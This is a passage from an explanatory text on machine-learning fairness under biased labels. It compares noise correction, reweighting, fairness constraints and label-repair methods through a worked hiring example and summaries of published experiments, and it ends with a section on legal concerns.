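### Three answers from the same records

In group B, noise correction with the right flip rate recovers the true shares of qualified applicants, 75% and 25%.

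Jiang and Nachum's weights, used here with demographic parity, give different figures. For two groups of equal size, their formula multiplies the odds of a positive label in group B by a factor and divides the odds in group A by the same factor. A factor of about 1.68 gives both groups the same share of qualified people.

| Applicants | Positive in the data | Noise correction | Jiang and Nachum's weights |
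|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong | 75% | 75% | 64% |
| A, weak | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| B, strong | 45% | 75% | 58% |
| B, weak | 15% | 25% | 23% |
| All of A | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| All of B | 30% | 50% | 40% |

The weights treat half of the 20-point gap as inflation of A's labels, although those labels are all correct. Demographic parity requires only that the gap close, and a change in either group can close it. The published algorithm produces these figures if the user designates both groups as protected. If only B is protected, A's labels keep their ordinary weights, and the estimates for B become 68% and 32%.

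Training under equal opportunity gives the rule "accept the strong" but no corrected probabilities. The other two methods lead to the same decisions, because only the strong applicants have estimates above 50%. The decisions can differ if the employer uses another cut-off. For example, if it interviewed everyone with an estimated chance of at least 60% of being qualified, Jiang and Nachum's weights would lead it to interview the strong applicants from A but not the equally qualified ones from B.

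### Where the decisions diverge

Suppose past assessors also favoured group A and recorded 20% of its unqualified applicants as qualified. The strong applicants in A then have 400 positive labels instead of 375, and the weak ones have 200 instead of 125. On these labels, the rule "accept the strong" has a TPR of 67% (400/600) in A and still 75% in B, so it violates equal opportunity even though it is the right rule.

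The harm this does depends on the kind of classifier. If it can decide some cases by lottery, the best choice under the constraint is to accept all the strong applicants in A and eight out of nine in B. This turns away about 42 qualified people in B and creates a true TPR gap of 8 percentage points. Without a lottery, only accepting everyone or rejecting everyone satisfies the constraint exactly, and rejecting everyone makes fewer errors on the recorded labels. Allowing a gap of 9 points would solve the problem, but the employer can't tell from the recorded labels that this is the tolerance to choose.

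Noise correction still works if the employer knows about the new errors. In A, the correction subtracts 0.2 from each share of positive labels and divides by 0.8, which turns 80% and 40% back into 75% and 25%. Demographic parity also leads to the right decisions, since it does not use the labels.

The next table adds two cases. "Right" means the method leads to the best decisions for the true labels. Noise correction uses the correct flip rates in every case.

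| Case | Noise correction | Equal opportunity | Jiang and Nachum's weights, both groups protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of B's qualified applicants marked unqualified | Right | Right | Right |
| The same, and 20% of A's unqualified applicants marked qualified | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 80% of B's qualified applicants marked unqualified | Right | Rejects everyone | Rejects everyone |
| No wrong labels, and B really has fewer qualified applicants | Right | Accepts too many in B | Accepts too many in B |

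Noise correction is right in every row only because it uses the correct flip rates. The first and last rows describe identical data, so an employer who used a 40% flip rate in the last row would make the same mistake as one who imposed the constraints. In the first row, an employer who believed assessors overlooked only 5% of the qualified applicants in B would reject the whole group, while equal opportunity would give the right answer without any estimate.

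### Accuracy on recorded labels

Researchers usually compare methods by how often their predictions match held-out labels. If these labels contain the same bias as the training data, the comparison favors the wrong classifier. The table shows this for the original running example.

| Rule | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the strong in A, reject everyone in B | 72.5% | 62.5% |
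| Accept the strong in both groups | 70.0% | 75.0% |

Judged by the recorded labels, treating the groups alike costs 2.5 points of accuracy. Judged by the true labels, it gains 12.5.

Wick, Panda and Tristan argue in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) that much of the trade-off many researchers see between fairness and accuracy comes from measuring accuracy against biased labels. Researchers acknowledge the bias when they design a fair classifier but overlook it when they evaluate the classifier. To test their argument, Wick and colleagues need data with both biased and unbiased labels. They simulate some datasets, with true labels that do not depend on the group. They also use the COMPAS data on reoffending, where they "declare by fiat that the labels have no label bias" and then add bias themselves.

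They compared ordinary training on biased labels with three methods that aim for equal acceptance rates. One adds a penalty for unequal rates to the training loss, and another applies the same penalty to additional people without labels. The third, reweighing, is an older method by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders that weights examples to make group and label statistically independent. In the running example, reweighing gives estimates of 67% and 18% in A and 56% and 22% in B, close to those from Jiang and Nachum's weights.

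The fairer classifiers sometimes had lower F1 scores when measured against the biased labels, which is the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy. But they did better than ordinarily trained classifiers when measured against the unbiased labels, and the gap grew with the amount of bias. The results were averages over ten simulated datasets or ten random splits of COMPAS.

Most of these tests assumed equal base rates, and Wick and colleagues had to remove some people from the COMPAS test data to equalize them. When they kept the original base rates, the fairness methods at first reduced accuracy even on the unbiased labels, and helped only once the added bias was large enough. The result therefore depends on equal base rates, which the constraint also assumes. Wick and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that equal base rates alone don't guarantee success, because a classifier that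 guesses at random also accepts both groups equally often.

A second experiment kept label bias at 20% and made positive examples from the disadvantaged group increasingly rare in the training data. Reweighing and the penalty computed on the training data then overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. The version of the penalty that measured acceptance rates on people without labels stayed close to parity, because that sample was not distorted. So a constraint that does not use labels can still fail if the people in the training data are unrepresentative.

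Evaluating against biased labels is also a problem when choosing settings. A researcher who tunes a method on biased validation labels may select the version that best reproduces the bias.

### Weights against peer loss

Few studies compare the two approaches directly. In *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared Jiang and Nachum's weights with group-weighted peer loss, Wang and colleagues' noise correction. They trained small neural networks on four datasets and flipped 20% or 40% of labels. In the one-sided tests, they flipped only positives from the disadvantaged group. In the two-sided tests, they also flipped negatives from the advantaged group at the same rate, much as in the changed example above.

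Their own method trains one network on each group and uses both to look for doubtful labels in the whole dataset. It applies the thresholds of confident learning, lowered to avoid discarding too many unusual but correct examples, then trains a third network on the remaining examples.

The table shows results at a 40% flip rate. Each cell gives the test error, then the gap in TPR between groups, in percentage points.

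| Dataset and flips | Jiang and Nachum's weights | Group-weighted peer loss | Filtering doubtful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, one-sided | 17.5% / 10 | 18.7% / 11 | 17.5% / 9 |
| Adult, two-sided | 20.1% / 18 | 24.3% / 16 | 16.8% / 15 |
| COMPAS, one-sided | 41.2% / 4 | 41.4% / 8 | 30.1% / 16 |
| COMPAS, two-sided | 35.2% / 16 | 46.8% / 17 | 31.9% / 17 |
| Credit card defaults, one-sided | 21.4% / 2 | 20.8% / 2 | 18.9% / 1 |
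| Credit card defaults, two-sided | 20.5% / 2 | 22.8% / 3 | 19.3% / 2 |
| Law students, one-sided | 9.4% / 1 | 11.0% / 6 | 9.2% / 8 |
| Law students, two-sided | 9.7% / 6 | 10.3% / 5 | 9.3% / 9 |

Across both flip rates, the weights had a lower error than peer loss in 15 of 16 comparisons. They had a smaller TPR gap in ten and a larger one in four. These results favour the constraint-based method, but peer loss may have been at a disadvantage. On COMPAS with two-sided flips, it did little better than a coin toss. Zhang and colleagues kept each method's settings fixed across experiments, although the best value of peer loss's coefficient α depends on the flip rates. They also did not test the corrected loss, which was more accurate than peer loss in some of Wang and colleagues' experiments.

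Filtering had the lowest error in 15 of the 16 tests. Zhang and colleagues also write that filtering consistently had the smallest fairness violations under one-sided flips, but in their figures for COMPAS and the law students, the weights left much smaller gaps than filtering did.

### Which constraints survive bias

Constraint-based methods differ greatly in how well they cope with biased data. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) tested this in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, using four real datasets and one synthetic one. They created 110 versions of each training set, 100 by removing different shares of the disadvantaged group's positive and negative examples and ten by flipping between 0% and 90% of that group's positive labels. They left the test data unaltered and ran each experiment five times.

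Many methods became less accurate and less fair as the bias grew. Ordinary logistic regression was fairly stable and often fairer than methods designed for fairness. Three methods held up well:

- reweighing;
- Jiang and Nachum's weights, tuned for equalized odds;
- exponentiated gradient, which enforces a constraint by choosing at random among several classifiers.

A version of exponentiated gradient that returns a single classifier was very unstable. Sharma and colleagues suggest that randomness may help when data are biased. It can help in the changed running example, where a lottery can satisfy a misleading constraint by rejecting one strong applicant in nine, while a fixed rule has to reject everyone.

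They also proved a bound on the error of reweighing, but it is very loose and applies when people are missing from the data, not when labels are flipped. Even if the four combinations of group and label are equally common, the bound is about 16 times the lowest possible error. In the running example, the lowest possible error is 25%, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The experiments did not include a noise-corrected loss, so they show which constraints are robust to bias but not whether correcting for flips would work better.

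### Repairing the labels first

Another way to deal with flips is to change doubtful labels and then train as usual. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, tested six such methods on nine public datasets. They treated one feature in each dataset as the protected attribute and added label errors at increasing rates. In one version, they gave some members of the protected group positive labels regardless of their original labels. In the second, they also gave some members of the unprotected group negative labels.

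Ordering-Based Label Noise Correction (OBNC) trains many classifiers and changes the labels that conflict most strongly with their predictions. It restored the most labels, but it produced classifiers that hardly differed from those trained on the noisy data. A method based on clusters of similar examples restored fewer labels and reduced unfairness the most, but it also reduced accuracy. A hybrid that combines clustering with two different classifiers gave the best balance between fairness and accuracy.

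The running example shows that restoring the correct labels is different from learning the best rule. Leaving B's labels alone keeps 800 of 1,000 correct. Labeling every strong applicant positive and every weak one negative makes only 750 correct, but a classifier trained on those labels learns the best rule.

The researchers also tried repairing the test labels with the same method they had used on the training labels. Three of the six methods then made the classifiers look more accurate than they were, so an auditor without true labels can't rely on label repair to create a test set.

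*Fair-OBNC* adds a fairness goal to OBNC. It changes a label only if doing so brings the groups' shares of positives closer together. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2024) tested it on the same kind of bank account data as in the GFLC comparison, where a positive label means fraud. Base rates were again equal in both age groups, and they flipped labels in only one group. The next table shows the share of all training labels that were correct when they flipped negative labels. The figures for no repair follow from the flip rate and the roughly equal group sizes. Massaging is another repair method that balances the groups.

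| Flip rate in one group | No repair | OBNC | Massaging | Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 97.5% | 75.2% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| 10% | about 95% | 77.3% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| 20% | about 90% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 92.4% |

OBNC damaged many more labels than it corrected, and massaging produced no net improvement. Fair-OBNC corrected more labels than it damaged, but at the 20% flip rate it left 11% of the honest applicants in the affected group labeled as fraudsters. It also gave that label to 4% of the honest applicants in the other group, who had been labeled correctly. Like Jiang and Nachum's weights in the running example, it closed part of the gap between the groups by changing outcomes for the unaffected group.

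On correct test labels, classifiers trained after Fair-OBNC were about as fair as those trained after prevalence sampling, which resamples the data until both groups have the same share of positives, though Fair-OBNC was clearly fairer at a 10% flip rate. With either method, classifiers found slightly fewer frauds than those trained on the unaltered data. The researchers averaged over many settings because they could not rely on noisy validation data to choose the best one. They ran no significance tests, but the results give little reason to prefer repairing individual labels to balancing the groups directly.

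### Image data and real errors

Selecting reliable examples is closely related to repairing labels. In *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a model pretrained on other images to identify reliable examples, and adjusted its assessments with a form of peer loss. On a set of celebrity photographs with 40% two-sided flips, accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 81.0% when training on a random selection, and the gap in positive predictions between men and women was 20 points instead of 31. But the task was to recognise heavy make-up, which women wear more often than men, so a perfect classifier would also have a gap. The tests compared the method only with other ways of selecting data, so they do not show how it compares with a fairness constraint or a corrected loss.

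More recent tests confirm that some fairness methods fail when the labels are wrong. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) includes results for FairBatch, which changes the mix of training examples to make a classifier fairer. On face photographs with a label bias of 0.4, FairBatch had an accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 77.0% for ordinary training, and the gap in positive predictions between groups was 25 points for both. With a bias of 0.2, FairBatch was less accurate and slightly less fair than ordinary training.

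*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports similar results. On the face images, fairness penalties and adversarial training brought little or no improvement. But on the cell images, where the bias was subtler, adversarial training gave a smaller gap (2.4 points) than learning each group's drawing style (3.6 points).

In most of these tests, a method can do well because the experiment matches its assumptions. The researchers flip labels at a fixed rate within a group, as a noise correction assumes, or start from equal base rates, as demographic parity assumes. They also treat the original dataset's labels as true, even for COMPAS, where the labels record arrests rather than crimes.

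Datasets that contain both real biased labels and better labels for the same people would avoid this problem. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, includes one such dataset but describes them as rare and often small. Adriaensen and colleagues used photographs in which annotators had often misjudged whether a person's mouth was slightly open. Training on cleaned labels improved the F1 score by about 10% over training on the original ones. A model that let the errors depend on smiling, blur and high cheekbones achieved part of that gain without the cleaned labels, and combining several of these explanations for the errors helped. These results support modelling real errors, though the label has little to do with discrimination.

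### Legal concerns

Jiang and Nachum, citing the legal analysis of Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, warn that training on modified labels or features may be illegal because it can look like training on falsified data. They extend the concern to some constrained methods that, in effect, penalise a classifier for predicting the recorded label. Their own method leaves every label as it is and changes only the weights.

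This objection applies most strongly to label repair. The corrected loss leaves the data unchanged, but for each positive label in group B, it includes the loss on the opposite label with a negative weight. The cost-weighted version uses only positive weights on the recorded labels, as Jiang and Nachum's method does, and leads to the same decisions in the running example. So if the objection is valid, a method's legality could depend on how its loss is written rather than on whom it accepts.

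Weighted and corrected training methods require the protected attribute only during training, but withholding it from the finished classifier can increase error and worsen fairness. In Jiang and Nachum's COMPAS test under demographic parity, the error rose from 35.4% to 42.6% when the classifier did not have the attribute. On Adult, it rose from 16.5% to 17.4%, and the fairness violation increased ninefold. The differences were small on the other three datasets.

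It is also easier to show a regulator that acceptance rates are equal than that flip rates are correct. As Wick and colleagues note, the four-fifths rule in US law is based on the ratio of groups' acceptance rates, which can be calculated without true labels. European law is less specific. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and address bias in their data, but *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* points out that recent regulation leaves open how they should do this.
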